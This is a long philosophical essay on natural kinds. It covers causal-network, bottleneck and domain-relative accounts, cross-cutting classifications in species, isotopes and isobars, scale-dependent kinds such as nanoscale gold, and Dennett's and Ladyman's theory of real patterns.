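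I think this reply works for boundaries, but less well for deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type. A fish's heart has two main chambers and a human's has four, and both pump blood by squeezing it past valves. Whether they contain one type of mechanism or two depends on how much detail we include. A realist can accept both groupings, because each supports inferences. A leaking valve will reduce the flow in either animal, but only the human heart keeps oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood apart. But accepting both means that mechanisms no longer determine which grouping a biologist should use.

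### Causal networks

Khalidi keeps Boyd's emphasis on causes but drops the requirement for a mechanism. On his account, the properties of a natural kind must be causally connected, but this can happen in many ways. One property may cause several others, which cause more in turn. Two properties may sustain each other, as when an ice sheet's brightness keeps the region cold by reflecting sunlight, and the cold preserves the bright ice. A kind is then a node in a causal network, where many causal connections meet, and Boyd's homeostatic clusters are a special case.

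Mill anticipated this when he recommended classifying things by properties that cause many others. But he sometimes wrote as if the clustering of properties in real Kinds were a brute fact, and Franklin and Franklin objected in 1888 that it should follow from general truths about causation.

Khalidi's account works best for the kinds that caused problems for Boyd. Similar selection pressures have favoured a division into male and female in very different animals, so male and female can be kinds even though the mechanisms of development differ. Causal networks exist at many scales, and Khalidi does not prioritise the smallest. He does not exclude minds either, since beliefs and desires are also causes.

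Electrons remain a difficulty. Their charge has many effects, but it doesn't appear to cause their mass or spin, so a causal theorist may have to accept that these properties simply occur together. The account is also somewhat vague about how many causal connections are enough to make a kind. Having a mass of one kilogram causes a set of scales to give a certain reading, but Khalidi doesn't want to count all one-kilogram objects as a kind.

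### Categories that serve many inquirers

A different approach defines natural kinds by their usefulness. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, starts with a crude version, on which natural kinds correspond to the categories that best serve our aims. If our only aim were to pick out three ceiling fans and a particular geranium, those four objects would form a natural kind, which is absurd. Counting only epistemic aims, such as prediction and explanation, rules out this case. But scientists might have studied only certain immune features or patterns of tooth wear, in which an animal can resemble some members of other species more than some members of its own. Different categories would then have served their aims best, and on this definition those categories would have corresponded to the natural kinds.

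Franklin-Hall's solution is that natural kinds match the categories that serve both actual inquirers and most "neighboring agents" well. These agents are possible inquirers whose epistemic aims and cognitive capacities differ somewhat from ours. A category doesn't have to be the best possible one for all of them. She calls such categories bottlenecks because many different purposes lead to them.

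One of her examples is the neuron. The neurons of snails and seals differ in many ways, but they all release chemical signals in response to chemical signals, which helps explain many kinds of behaviour. Researchers with different questions will therefore need the category. Clustering has a similar effect. Copper's colour and conductivity go together, so people interested in either property can draw the same boundary. Constellations fail the test because navigators could have divided the stars in other ways that worked equally well, and anyone who had grown up with another division would find that one more useful.

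Bottlenecks can exist at any scale, but which ones exist depends partly on what the inquirers can do. If every inquirer in the range could follow individual molecules without effort, some coarse categories might not be worth having.

Franklin-Hall calls her account anti-realist. We decide how similar to us an agent must be to count as a neighbour, and she thinks her definition of natural kinds is correct only because of our values. She wants categories that will still be useful to future scientists with different interests, and accepts that someone without this aim might prefer another definition.

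Her main argument against realism is that scientists would need luck to find the real kinds. Realists believe natural kinds are independent of us, but they learn what the kinds are from scientific categories, which depend partly on scientists' priorities. For example, the philosopher Robin Hendry suggested that chemists who cared more about the speed of reactions might have defined elements partly by atomic weight. If other priorities would have led to other categories, it seems a remarkable coincidence that ours led to the real ones. Realists might reply that scientists with bad priorities would make bad predictions and correct themselves. But Franklin-Hall imagines one scientist who wants to explain every detail and another who cares only about the coarsest patterns. They would use very different categories, and each could succeed by their own standards.

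This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks there are only a few natural kinds. It is much less serious for pluralists, who can say that scientists with different priorities would have found different real kinds, so scientists didn't need luck to find real ones.

Franklin-Hall's own account is probably best described as a refined form of observer-relativity. All the inquirers in a given range could be wrong about whether a category serves them, just as a plant can be poisonous to most mammals without anyone knowing, but we still choose the range. We could try to avoid choosing by including every possible inquirer, but some would have aims strange enough to make any given category useless, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a category to serve "most" of an unlimited collection of inquirers.

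### Natural for what?

Boyd wrote that a kind's naturalness, its "suitability for explanation and induction", is relative to a discipline. Magnus (2018) develops this in *How to be a Realist about Natural Kinds*, arguing that the basic statement has the logical form "K is a natural kind for domain D" rather than "K is a natural kind". Predators are a natural kind for ecology but not for particle physics, and the reverse is true of top quarks, which are heavy elementary particles.

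Magnus uses this to answer Franklin-Hall. If biologists had studied only immune features, they would have been investigating a different domain and discovered different facts. The facts about the domain they actually study would have stayed the same. He compares this to two people finding different rooms in their own houses, a difference that doesn't make the rooms subjective.

Other realists want kinds to be natural without qualification. Alexander Bird and Emma Tobin hold that if there are natural divisions among things, there is a fact of the matter about whether a classification is natural. Marion Godman accepts that a kind must have some connection to theoretical concerns, but sees no reason why the same kind should be natural in one domain and not in another. In *Unity of Science*, Tahko (2021) defends a related view he calls natural kind monism, on which a single notion of natural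 kind applies to all the sciences. His view still allows many kinds at higher levels.

Whether relativity to a domain threatens realism depends on what the domain includes. If it includes only objects and events, such as animals and what they eat, realism isn't threatened. If it also includes scientists' aims, instruments and background theories, scientists might be able to make almost any category succeed by adjusting those. Magnus calls categories that succeed in this way "fungible" and doesn't count them as natural kinds. He adds that scientists rarely have so much freedom, because their instruments and methods embody what they have already learned about the world.

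Magnus is less sure about very narrow domains. Franklin-Hall imagines scientists who care only about how materials behave in centrifuges and so classify things by density. Magnus says he doesn't know exactly which kinds would be natural for that domain, because the answer depends on what the world is like. But if any collection of phenomena can be a domain, many trivial categories will be natural for some domain. To exclude them, Magnus would need a way to decide which domains are worth considering, which is close to the unqualified standard his opponents want.

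### What has to be independent of minds?

Realists usually say that natural kinds are mind-independent, but they need to specify what has to be independent. The requirement can't apply to a kind's members, since people make synthetic elements. Franklin-Hall suggests that it applies to the facts about which groups form natural kinds. Magnus replies that these facts are hard to separate from facts about the members. For example, people could change parrots so much that the birds formed several kinds or none.

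A more recent proposal applies the test to whatever unifies a kind's properties. Einsteinium passes, even though people make it in nuclear reactors, because physical laws that nobody chose explain its atoms' properties. Depression would pass if its symptoms had a common cause of the right sort, but would fail if "depression" were only a convenient label for the effects of several unrelated causes.

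This is an improvement, because it doesn't exclude psychological kinds in advance. But it needs an independent account of what can unify properties. If mechanisms do, Craver's objection applies again; and nobody knows what unifies the properties of electrons.

Ian Hacking's looping kinds are a harder test for realists. One of his main examples was multiple personality. Psychiatrists diagnosed very few cases before the 1970s, and the early patients typically had two or three personalities. As the diagnosis spread, patients learned what doctors expected, their symptoms became more elaborate, and doctors revised their descriptions to match. By Hacking's account, the average number of personalities per patient reached 17 within about a decade.

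Medical categories can also change bacteria, since doctors prescribe antibiotics for infections they classify as bacterial, and resistant strains then spread. Hacking's point was that people, unlike bacteria, can change because they know how others classify them. Such changes can make induction unreliable. A psychiatrist who generalised from the early patients to those of ten years later would have been badly wrong, partly because of the category she was using.

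As with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the influence was causal, and psychiatrists didn't control its effects. But the classification was among the causes that held the cluster together, so a realist who requires a mind-independent unifying principle must decide whether to allow such causes. Khalidi, who accepts kinds that minds help to cause, can allow them and say that this kind was real but projectible only over short periods.

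Chakravartty thinks realism about kinds themselves fails. He calls something mind-independent if its existence doesn't depend on anyone thinking that it exists. He then asks where a realist who accepts many overlapping kinds will stop accepting more.

A realist could accept only the natural categories. But Chakravartty argues that the usual signs of naturalness, such as scientific authority or importance, reflect human preferences. For people who fish, a category that includes both whales and fish may support useful inferences, and he sees no neutral standpoint from which biologists' purposes are better. Choosing one of these signs as the test would therefore be a convention. Alternatively, a realist could accept every category that supports successful induction. That would include money, which exists as money only because people think it does, so the realist would be calling a mind-dependent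 kind mind-independent.

The second part of this argument seems weaker than the first. A realist could accept every inductively successful category except those that depend on people believing they exist, and Chakravartty's own example of money shows we can identify at least some of these. Khalidi would reject the argument at an earlier step, since he doesn't think kinds have to be mind-independent in this sense.

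They also disagree about what realism requires. Chakravartty thinks it requires kinds to exist over and above the properties and causal relations of their members. Khalidi and Magnus both set aside the question of whether any such extra entity exists. Chakravartty still allows that statements about kinds can be objectively true, just as a philosopher who believes only in particles arranged like tables can truly say that a table is a metre high. On his view, it can be a mind-independent fact that samples of beryllium melt at 1560 K, even if the kind beryllium does not exist as an additional thing.

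## Can two correct classifications of the same things cut across each other?

Two classifications cut across each other when a group in one shares some members with a group in the other, but each group also has members the other lacks. In a pack of cards, the hearts and the kings share the king of hearts, but the queen of hearts is not a king and the king of spades is not a heart. Nested groups do not cut across each other, because one lies wholly inside the other, as the isotopes of hydrogen lie inside hydrogen. Dividing one thing into parts of different sizes is not cross-cutting either. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, notes that scientists may describe a pig as molecules, as cells or as metabolic systems, but a molecule and a cell are not rival groups for the same item.

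Partial overlap is a problem for monists, whose single hierarchy has no room for it, but not necessarily for realists, since a card can be both a heart and a king without contradiction. Chakravartty (2011), in *Scientific Realism and Ontological Relativity*, separates the claim that mind-independent entities and processes exist from the claim that they have a unique structure, which he calls taxonomic monism. Realists often combine the two, but he thinks they need only the first. It still has to be shown that scientists use cross-cutting classifications that are both correct, rather than ones that will eventually be revised.

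### Species

Biologists define species in several ways. Under the biological concept, a species is a set of populations whose members interbreed, or could, but don't interbreed with other populations. Under the phylogenetic concept, it is roughly the smallest group with its own line of descent that biologists can distinguish from all others by an inherited trait. Under the ecological concept, its members share a niche, or way of living in their surroundings. Chakravartty adds the phenetic concept, which relies on overall resemblance. He argues that these concepts serve different scientific ends and yield structures that don't map onto one another.

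The bur oak and the swamp white oak are North American trees that differ in their leaves and drought tolerance but hybridise where they meet. A biologist who strictly applied the biological species concept would merge them, while one who classified by niche would keep them separate. Leigh Van Valen, who proposed the ecological species concept in 1976, suggested that bur oaks in Quebec may exchange more genes with nearby swamp white oaks than with bur oaks in Texas. If so, sorting by niche groups the Quebec bur oaks with the Texan ones, while sorting by gene exchange groups them with the swamp white oaks nearby.

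Van Valen was guessing about the gene exchange, but in 1991 Alan Whittemore and Barbara Schaal found that white oaks of different species growing in the same area often share a type of chloroplast DNA that distant members of their own species lack. Oaks inherit this DNA from the tree that bore the acorn, so it records part of their ancestry. A forester who wants to know which trees will survive a dry summer should sort them by niche, and a geneticist who wants to trace how oaks spread after the last ice age should sort them by chloroplast type. Both groupings support inferences, and neither is a subdivision of the other.

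In most disagreements between species concepts, one biologist probably only divides a group that another leaves whole. Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies*, collected published cases in which biologists had classified the same organisms under a phylogenetic concept and under some other concept. The phylogenetic classifications contained 48 per cent more species, with smaller populations and ranges. Dividing the same organisms into 148 species instead of 100 reduces the average population by about a third. The 48 per cent figure may be too high for living things in general, because biologists are more likely to reclassify groups whose boundaries are already in doubt.

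This matters for conservation. Under one criterion of the Red List, the main international list of threatened species, a species can count as vulnerable if it has fewer than 10,000 mature individuals and is declining. A declining species with 15,000 would not meet this criterion, but if taxonomists divided it into three equal species, all three could, even though no animals had died. *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* raises this objection to the phylogenetic concept and repeats a critical term for the result, "taxonomic inflation". *New perspectives on the nature of species* defends the concept as the one unit that evolutionary, population and conservation biologists all need. It claims that the concept has the advantage of applying to populations that live apart, where nobody can observe whether they would interbreed.

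### Four giraffes and 11,131 birds

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List, long treated giraffes as a single species with nine subspecies. In IUCN's *An Evaluation of the Taxonomic Status of Giraffe (Giraffa spp.)*, published in August 2025, its specialists combined evidence on physical traits, genetic divergence and geography, and recognised the northern, reticulated, Masai and southern giraffes as four separate species. The Red List still listed giraffes as one species in November 2025, with a review planned for 2026, according to CMS (2025), the secretariat of the UN treaty on migratory species.

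TRT World's *Africa's giraffes aren't all the same* gives estimates of about 7,000 northern, 21,000 reticulated, 44,000 Masai and 69,000 southern giraffes. The northern species is only a twentieth of the total, so its extinction would barely change a count that treated all giraffes as one species.

The four giraffe species all lie inside the old single species, so the two classifications nest rather than cut across each other. Much of the disagreement is about rank, since a biologist could accept every finding about the four groups and still call them subspecies. Giraffes from different groups have produced young in zoos, which favours a single species if "could interbreed" includes captivity. Coimbra and colleagues reported in 2023 that three of the groups hybridise only to a limited extent in the wild in Kenya. Knowing exactly how often they hybridise would not settle whether they are separate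 species, because that depends partly on what "species" means. IFAW's *How new science is changing giraffe conservation* notes that some taxonomists still dispute the number of species.

Ornithologists had a similar problem on a larger scale because their four widely used world checklists disagreed. In *AviList*, Rheindt, Donald and colleagues (2025) resolved more than 1,000 disagreements about species and introduced a unified list of 11,131. They wanted one list mainly because a name that refers to different birds in different databases causes trouble for conservation, trade and law. That reason for agreeing on a list would be just as good if there were several correct ways to divide birds.

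Unification is also incomplete. The compilers of the Howard and Moore checklist did not join AviList. eBird (2025), a database of bird sightings, listed 11,167 species in its own update that year, though it expected to match AviList fully by October 2026. As of June 2026, AviList (2026) had made no taxonomic changes since its first edition and planned the next for September or October.

A committee settled the disputed cases by majority vote. Voting doesn't prove that bird species are conventions, because a jury also votes and can be wrong about what happened. But some of the committee's votes probably did settle a convention. When it considered whether the Mexican duck is a separate species from the mallard, its members could have agreed about every bird's plumage, ancestry and mates and still disagreed about how different birds must be to count as separate species.

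One of AviList's decisions cut across an older classification. Ornithologists had treated the striated swallow of Asia as one species and the red-rumped swallow of Asia, Africa and Europe as another. AviList grouped the striated swallow with the Asian red-rumped birds, and made the African birds and the European birds separate species. The old and new groups partly overlap, but the committee meant the new classification to replace the old one. Two cross-cutting classifications are therefore evidence for pluralism only if both remain useful once all the evidence has been gathered.

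### Elements, isotopes and isobars

Monists may prefer to look for kinds in chemistry. Before 1913, chemists identified elements by their reactions and their atomic weights, which sometimes conflicted. Cobalt is slightly heavier than nickel (58.93 versus 58.69), but its chemical behaviour puts it before nickel in the periodic table. Lead from uranium ores has an atomic weight of about 206, while ordinary lead has one of 207.2, and no chemist could separate the two by a reaction. Frederick Soddy named such varieties "isotopes" in 1913.

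In 1913 and 1914, Henry Moseley measured the X-rays that elements give off when electrons strike them. The frequency ν of the strongest line closely followed a simple rule:

ν ≈ 2.47 × 10¹⁵ (Z − 1)² hertz

Here Z is a whole number that goes up by one from each element to the next. Moseley identified it with the positive charge of the nucleus, which physicists now explain by the number of protons. The rule gives 1.67 × 10¹⁸ hertz for cobalt (Z = 27) and 1.80 × 10¹⁸ hertz for nickel (Z = 28). Ordering the elements by charge therefore put cobalt before nickel, the order needed to fit their chemical properties.

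Chemists could still have counted each isotope as a separate element, and Kazimierz Fajans argued that they should. Friedrich Paneth and George de Hevesy opposed him because isotopes behaved alike in chemical tests. An international committee adopted nuclear charge as the definition in 1923. By then Francis Aston had separated isotopes by mass and shown that many atomic weights were averages. Chlorine's weight of 35.45 is the average for a mixture of about three atoms of mass 35 to one of mass 37, so the old measure depended partly on the proportions of isotopes in a sample.

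Classifying atoms by nuclear charge explains why isotopes of an element react alike, but it leaves out some effects of mass. These effects are largest for hydrogen, because the nucleus of deuterium, the isotope in heavy water, has twice the mass of an ordinary hydrogen nucleus.

| | Ordinary water | Heavy water |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular mass | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| Freezing point | 0.0 °C | 3.8 °C |
| Boiling point | 100.0 °C | 101.4 °C |
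| Density at 25 °C | 0.997 g/cm³ | 1.104 g/cm³ |

Mass also changes the speed of reactions. At room temperature, a bond between carbon and ordinary hydrogen can break about seven times as fast as one between carbon and deuterium, because the heavier atom vibrates with less energy and so needs more energy to break free. The two isotopes of chlorine differ in mass by only about 6 per cent, so the effect on their reaction speeds is much smaller. Charge was therefore a much better choice for the periodic table as a whole than it would have been for hydrogen alone.

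Isotopes only subdivide elements, but physicists also sort atoms by mass number, the total number of protons and neutrons, and call atoms with the same mass number isobars. Potassium-40 belongs with potassium-39 by element and with argon-40 and calcium-40 by mass number, so the two groupings cut across each other. Chemists can predict from the element that potassium-40 will react violently with water, as all potassium does. Physicists look for the products of its beta decay among its isobars, because beta decay turns a neutron into a proton or the reverse and leaves the total unchanged. Potassium-40 decays into calcium-40 and argon-40 with a half-life of about 1.25 billion years, and geologists use the argon to date rocks.

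### Dupré, Kitcher and the monists

John Dupré's promiscuous realism holds that there are countless overlapping kinds and that we discover them. It began with cases in which ordinary and scientific categories differ. In 1981 he pointed out that botanists put onions and garlic in the lily family, although cooks don't call them lilies. He didn't think this made the cooks wrong, since organisms really are similar and different in many ways, and he saw no reason to think that one of these ways is privileged for all purposes. Botanists have since moved onions to the amaryllis family, but this has given cooks no reason to change how they classify them.

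Philip Kitcher defended a narrower pluralism about species in 1984. He accepted only groupings based on relations that matter to biologists, which excludes a cook's groupings. But he thought biologists ask two broad kinds of question, one about the structure of organisms and the other about their history, and that these can require different groupings. Bacteria, for example, can pass genes for drug resistance to distant relatives. A doctor choosing an antibiotic needs to group strains by the resistance genes they carry, while an investigator tracing an outbreak needs to group them by descent.

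Monists can reply that such groupings are derivative. The numbers of protons and neutrons in an atom determine both its element and its mass number, so a physicist can plot every type of nucleus on one grid, with elements as rows and isobars as diagonals. On this view, the types of nucleus are the real kinds, and the rows and diagonals are just convenient ways of grouping them.

This works well for atoms, because the grid explains why both groupings succeed. But Chakravartty objects that a single structure at the bottom doesn't imply a single structure overall. For that, a monist must also claim that only the bottom level really exists, and Chakravartty finds no support for this claim in the sciences. He also doubts that biology reduces to physics in the required way, or that chemistry has only one classification. For example, mirror-image molecules may need to be counted as the same in some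 chemical contexts and as different in others.

Another monist reply is that some groupings explain less than others. "Vegetable" helps a cook plan a meal and does little else, whereas shared descent helps a biologist predict anatomy, biochemistry and diseases that nobody has yet examined. This is a good reason to prefer descent as a general guide to organisms, but it doesn't make the other groupings incorrect. Nor does descent always explain more. The category of decomposers, which ignores descent, better explains why dead leaves disappear from a forest floor.

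Kevin de Queiroz probably offers the best monist reply about species. He argues that the rival concepts all concern separately evolving lineages, and that interbreeding, niche and distinctive traits are different kinds of evidence for them. As two lineages separate, they may become recognisable by their traits before they lose the ability to interbreed, or the other way round. Biologists who use different tests will therefore disagree for a time about whether there is one lineage or two. This account fits the giraffes well, since IUCN's specialists treated various measurements as evidence on one question. It fits the oaks less well, because they keep exchanging genes without merging, and it isn't clear that one answer about how separate they are would serve the forester and the geneticist equally well.

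### Three objects or seven?

Pluralist realists need to be able to say how much of a classification comes from the world and how much from convention. Chakravartty thinks they can, but he notes that many antirealists consider the two inseparable, and he counts Hilary Putnam's later philosophy among their views. Putnam's best-known argument, from 1987, concerns a tiny imaginary world that contains three individuals, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Most people would say it contains three objects. But some logicians hold that any individuals taken together form a further object, their sum, and by their count there are seven:

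- x₁, x₂ and x₃
- x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃
- x₁ + x₂ + x₃

These seven objects correspond to the eight classes in Watanabe's theorem without the empty one, and n individuals give 2ⁿ − 1 objects. Putnam concluded that the question of how many objects really exist has no answer until someone chooses how to use "object". He called this conceptual relativity and thought it counted against the idea that the world comes already divided into objects.

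However, the two speakers may disagree only about the word "object". Suppose x₁ is red and x₂ is black. The speaker who counts seven says that some object is partly red and partly black. The other denies this, but can translate it as "there is a red individual and there is a black individual", and agree. Likewise, "there are seven objects" becomes "there are seven ways to choose one or more of the individuals". No experiment could favour one speaker, because both expect the same things to happen. If one of them claimed there was a fourth individual, no such translation would be available, and they would have to check whether it existed.

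Some metaphysicians think a real question remains, because they believe that whether sums exist is a fact about the world, not about language. But even if they are right, the example has little bearing on elements or oaks. Intertranslatable descriptions aren't rivals because they convey the same information in different words. Cross-cutting classifications convey different information. An atom's mass number can't be worked out from the fact alone that it is potassium, and a mass number of 40 alone doesn't settle whether it is potassium. These classifications aren't rivals either, because both can be true of the same atom.

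Putnam later made a similar distinction. He kept the term "conceptual relativity" for equivalent descriptions that seem to conflict, and used "conceptual pluralism" for cases such as describing a room by its furniture and by its particles, where neither description can replace the other.

Putnam could still object that the translation starts from three individuals, and that counting them already involves a choice. He compared the realist's world to dough that people cut into biscuits, and asked what the parts of the dough are before anyone cuts it. For the imaginary world there may be no answer, since Putnam specified nothing about it beyond the individuals. Potassium-40 is different, because its proton number and its mass number each have measurable effects, which would remain even if a physicist ignored one of the numbers.

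## Are some kinds real only at certain scales?

Every atom of potassium-40 has the same proton number and mass number. But many properties people use to recognise a substance, such as its colour and melting point, belong only to large groups of atoms, and they can change when a sample is small enough.

### Gold at different sizes

A gold ring is yellow and melts at 1064 °C. A liquid containing gold particles about 13 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) is ruby red, as Qijin He notes in a thesis on gold nanomaterials. Each particle contains about 70,000 atoms. Light pushes the particle's free electrons back and forth together, and at this size they respond most strongly to green light, so the particles absorb green and let red through. Sustainable Nano's *What gives gold nanoparticles their color?* (2019) shows a row of such liquids whose colours change as the particles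 get larger.

Even smaller gold particles are not metallic. Chemists at Carnegie Mellon University found that a cluster of 246 gold atoms was not a metal, but a cluster of 279, only 33 atoms larger, was (Duffy, 2018, *Gold Nanoclusters Make Sharp Transition from Nonmetallic to Metallic*).

Gold's reactivity also changes with size. In bulk, gold hardly reacts with anything, but in 1987 Masatake Haruta and his colleagues reported that gold particles a few nanometres across, attached to certain metal oxides, help carbon monoxide combine with oxygen at temperatures far below 0 °C. One reason is that smaller particles have a larger share of their atoms at the surface: less than one in a million for a centimetre cube, about one in ten for a 13-nanometre sphere and more than half for a 2-nanometre one. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *From solid gold to nanometric gold* attributes gold's new properties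 below a few tens of nanometres to surface effects, quantum effects and the confinement of electromagnetic fields.

All these samples have atomic number 79, so an essentialist can rightly call them all gold. But we can infer from "gold" that a piece is yellow or melts at 1064 °C only if the piece is large enough. Atomic number still matters, since silver particles of a similar size give a yellow liquid. An essentialist can correctly add that a particle's colour follows from its atomic number together with the number and arrangement of its atoms and its surroundings. This means that the element alone isn't enough to predict the colour, and a chemist needs a narrower category, such as "gold spheres 10 to 20 nanometres across in water".

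Bursten, Hartmann and Millstone (2016), in *Conceptual Analysis for Nanoscience*, ask which categories chemists can carry over from large pieces of metal to very small ones. Few chemists would deny that a 20-nanometre particle has a surface. For a cluster of seven atoms, however, a model of its electrons predicts reactions better than its "surface curvature" does. The category "alloy" is similarly hard to carry over. A single grain of metal in an ordinary alloy can be more than 1,000 nanometres wide, far larger than a whole nanoparticle. In a nanoparticle, one foreign atom can noticeably change how the electrons behave.

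Millstone, a chemist, once hoped for a classification of nanomaterials like the periodic table. She and Bursten discuss how she came to doubt that such a table was feasible or even desirable. The periodic table orders elements by a single whole number, the atomic number, but nanoparticles of the same element can differ in size, shape and surface chemistry, and size and shape can vary by small degrees.

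Duration matters as well as length. In *Structure as Abstraction*, Hendry (2016) argues that one substance can have different structures at different scales of energy, time and length. In liquid water, a hydrogen bond between two molecules typically lasts about a trillionth of a second. Over a much shorter time, the molecules form a definite network, but over a microsecond only an average arrangement remains. Hendry also thinks that a chemist's interests affect which structure she describes. Her interests don't affect how long the bonds last, though.

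### Measuring with different rulers

Even a length can depend on scale. The Koch curve is a jagged line that starts as a straight segment one metre long. Replace the middle third of the segment with two sides of an equilateral triangle, which leaves four segments, each a third of a metre long. Then do the same to each of those, and continue forever. A surveyor who steps a ruler along the finished curve gets these results:

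| Ruler | Steps | Measured length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 | 1.00 m |
| 33.3 cm | 4 | 1.33 m |
| 11.1 cm | 16 | 1.78 m |
| 3.7 cm | 64 | 2.37 m |
| 1.2 cm | 256 | 3.16 m |

Each time the ruler becomes a third as long, the surveyor needs four times as many steps, so the measured length grows by a factor of 4/3. The measured length has no upper limit, and no row in the table gives the "true" length.

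However, the curve's dimension, which mathematicians call D, is the same for every ruler in the table. If r is the ruler's length in metres, the number of steps is r⁻ᴰ and the measured length is r¹⁻ᴰ, where 3ᴰ = 4. This gives D = ln 4 / ln 3, or about 1.26. For a straight line, D is 1, because a ruler three times shorter needs three times as many steps.

Two surveyors who measure the same coastline with rulers of different lengths will report different totals without contradicting each other, and each can calculate what the other will find. The total depends on the scale of measurement and not on anyone's opinion, since a surveyor chooses the ruler but not the result. A value that depends on scale can still obey a law that holds across scales, and physicists use a method called renormalisation to find such laws in matter.

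The law may hold only over a limited range of scales. If someone draws the curve but stops after four rounds, its shortest segments are 1.2 centimetres long. Shorter rulers that fit those segments exactly will all give the same length, 3.16 metres, so the dimension at those scales is 1. Real coastlines also follow a law like this only over some lengths.

### Bar codes and compression

To decide whether a whole category exists at some scale, we need a test of existence. The most influential one comes from Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991). He wanted to know in what sense beliefs are real if they help us predict what people do but may not correspond to separate structures in the brain, and he started with the example of patterns made of dots.

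Dennett printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row was supposed to alternate ten black dots with ten white dots, starting with black, to form a pattern of five black squares that he called "bar code". He let random noise change some of the dots, from 1 per cent in frame D to 50 per cent in frame F.

Anyone can transmit a frame by reporting the colour of every dot. This list, called the bit map, takes 900 bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the bit map. Dennett concluded that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description, whether or not anyone can find that description.

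For these frames, he suggested stating the bar-code rule and then listing the exceptions. Identifying one of 900 dots takes ten bits, so listing nine exceptions takes 90 bits. A more efficient code can list the exceptions in fewer bits, about 900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] on average if noise changes each dot with probability p.

| Frame | Noise | Cost of listing exceptions | Cost with the best code |
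|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 90 bits | 73 bits |
| B | 10% | 900 bits | 422 bits |
| A and C | 25% | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
| E | 33% | 2,970 bits | 823 bits |
| F | 50% | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

The rule itself may need a few dozen more bits. A simple list of exceptions therefore saves space only for frame D, but the best code also reveals a pattern in A, B, C and E, though the saving in E is small. A similar test by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, which Geometry Matters reproduces, uses six increasingly noisy images of 65 kilobytes each. They compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes, so having a pattern is a matter of degree.

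Frame F looks like pure noise, but it has a pattern by Dennett's own criterion if the whole program that generates it takes fewer than 900 bits. Dennett treats the frame's bar code as obliterated, because calling it a bar code saves no bits. But his noise came from a short computer routine, and he notes that anyone with such a routine can reproduce its output exactly.

Whether people can see a pattern also depends on how the data are presented. If someone converts frame B into a string of hexadecimal digits, the bar code is no longer visible. Dennett thinks the pattern is still there, and that creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that we miss.

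Dennett also allows two observers to find different patterns in the same data. Jones sees a bar code with 33 per cent noise. Brown finds an additional pattern in the noise and makes mistakes only 5 per cent of the time. If each bets one pound at even odds on each new dot, Jones makes about £34 in 100 bets and Brown about £90. But if Brown's calculations take three times as long, Jones can place 300 bets in the same time and make about £102. Dennett sees no need to say that only one of them has found the real pattern.

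This is right as long as Jones claims only that his bets will succeed about two-thirds of the time. If he claimed that nobody could predict the noise, Brown would have refuted him.

### Gliders

Dennett's next example, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, has different objects at different scales. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. At each tick of a clock, if exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next tick. Otherwise it will be off.

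In Conway's Game of Life, the cells stay fixed, but a pattern of five live cells called a glider changes shape and reappears after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. After eight ticks, it shares no cells with the original. Someone who knows about gliders can predict that it will be 100 cells further along the diagonal after 400 ticks, without applying the rule to any cells. But the prediction fails if something gets in the glider's way, so it is less reliable than calculating every cell.

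Programmers can in principle combine gliders and other patterns into a general-purpose computer, which could play chess against itself. Dennett cites an estimate of about 10¹³ cells for a self-reproducing machine that includes such a computer. With cells one millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. The chess player exists only at a scale far larger than a single cell. An observer who recognised the game could guess the next move by thinking about chess, while one who knew only the rule would need to calculate the states of trillions of cells over many thousands of ticks.

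### From patterns to what exists

In their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, James Ladyman and Don Ross developed Dennett's idea into a general theory of what exists. They proposed that claims about what exists "should be relativized to (real, mind-independent) scales at which nature is measurable" (quoted in Creţu, *Natural Kinds as Real Patterns*). There are no cats at the quantum scale and no mountains at the scales of astrophysics. A lineage of animals undergoes no natural selection over a short enough period, because selection requires many births.

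On their view, to exist is to be a real pattern. Their definition is technical, but it has roughly two conditions:

- Projectibility: some device that the laws of physics allow could use the pattern to predict further cases.
- Economy: the pattern provides information about something with less computation than a bit map needs, and no cheaper real pattern makes it unnecessary.

A glider meets both conditions. A pair of gliders on opposite sides of the grid probably doesn't count as another real pattern, because tracking each glider separately gives the same predictions. The economy condition uses logical depth, roughly the amount of computation needed to produce data from a very short description. Dennett's criterion used only the length of the description.

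Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, keeps the central idea but warns against relying too much on the Game of Life. The game's grid has a lowest level, the cells, which determine everything else. But physicists have no single fundamental theory, and Ladyman thinks we shouldn't assume that nature has a lowest level. A glider also appears in only one kind of data, whereas scientists usually accept that an object exists after detecting it in several independent ways, which he calls triangulation. For example, some physicists accepted atoms only when very different experiments gave the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance.

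Ladyman says that all existing theories have an "effective" ontology, meaning that the things they describe exist only within some range of scales. An engineer treats an iron bar as continuous, while a physicist treats it as a lattice of atoms with gaps between them. These descriptions contradict each other unless they are qualified by scale. The bar behaves like a continuous solid over lengths much greater than the spacing of its atoms. Similarly, some clouds in space contain fewer atoms per litre than the best laboratory vacuum, yet they behave as gases over astronomical distances.

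Ladyman argues that the world limits what we can usefully ignore, so "effective" doesn't just mean useful to someone, as a critic might claim. The critic could cite the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who defined a particle as a body small enough for us to ignore the distances between its parts "for the purposes of our investigation". An astronomer can treat a planet as a point, but nobody can predict an electron's behaviour with classical mechanics, whatever their purposes.

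Creţu adds the number of things as another kind of scale. A botanist who had seen only one tree could not sort trees into kinds, because she would have nothing to compare it with. More specimens can also change which differences matter. When physicists knew only electrons and protons, they could tell them apart by either mass or charge. The positron, discovered in 1932, has the electron's mass and the proton's charge, so physicists then needed both properties to tell the three particles apart.

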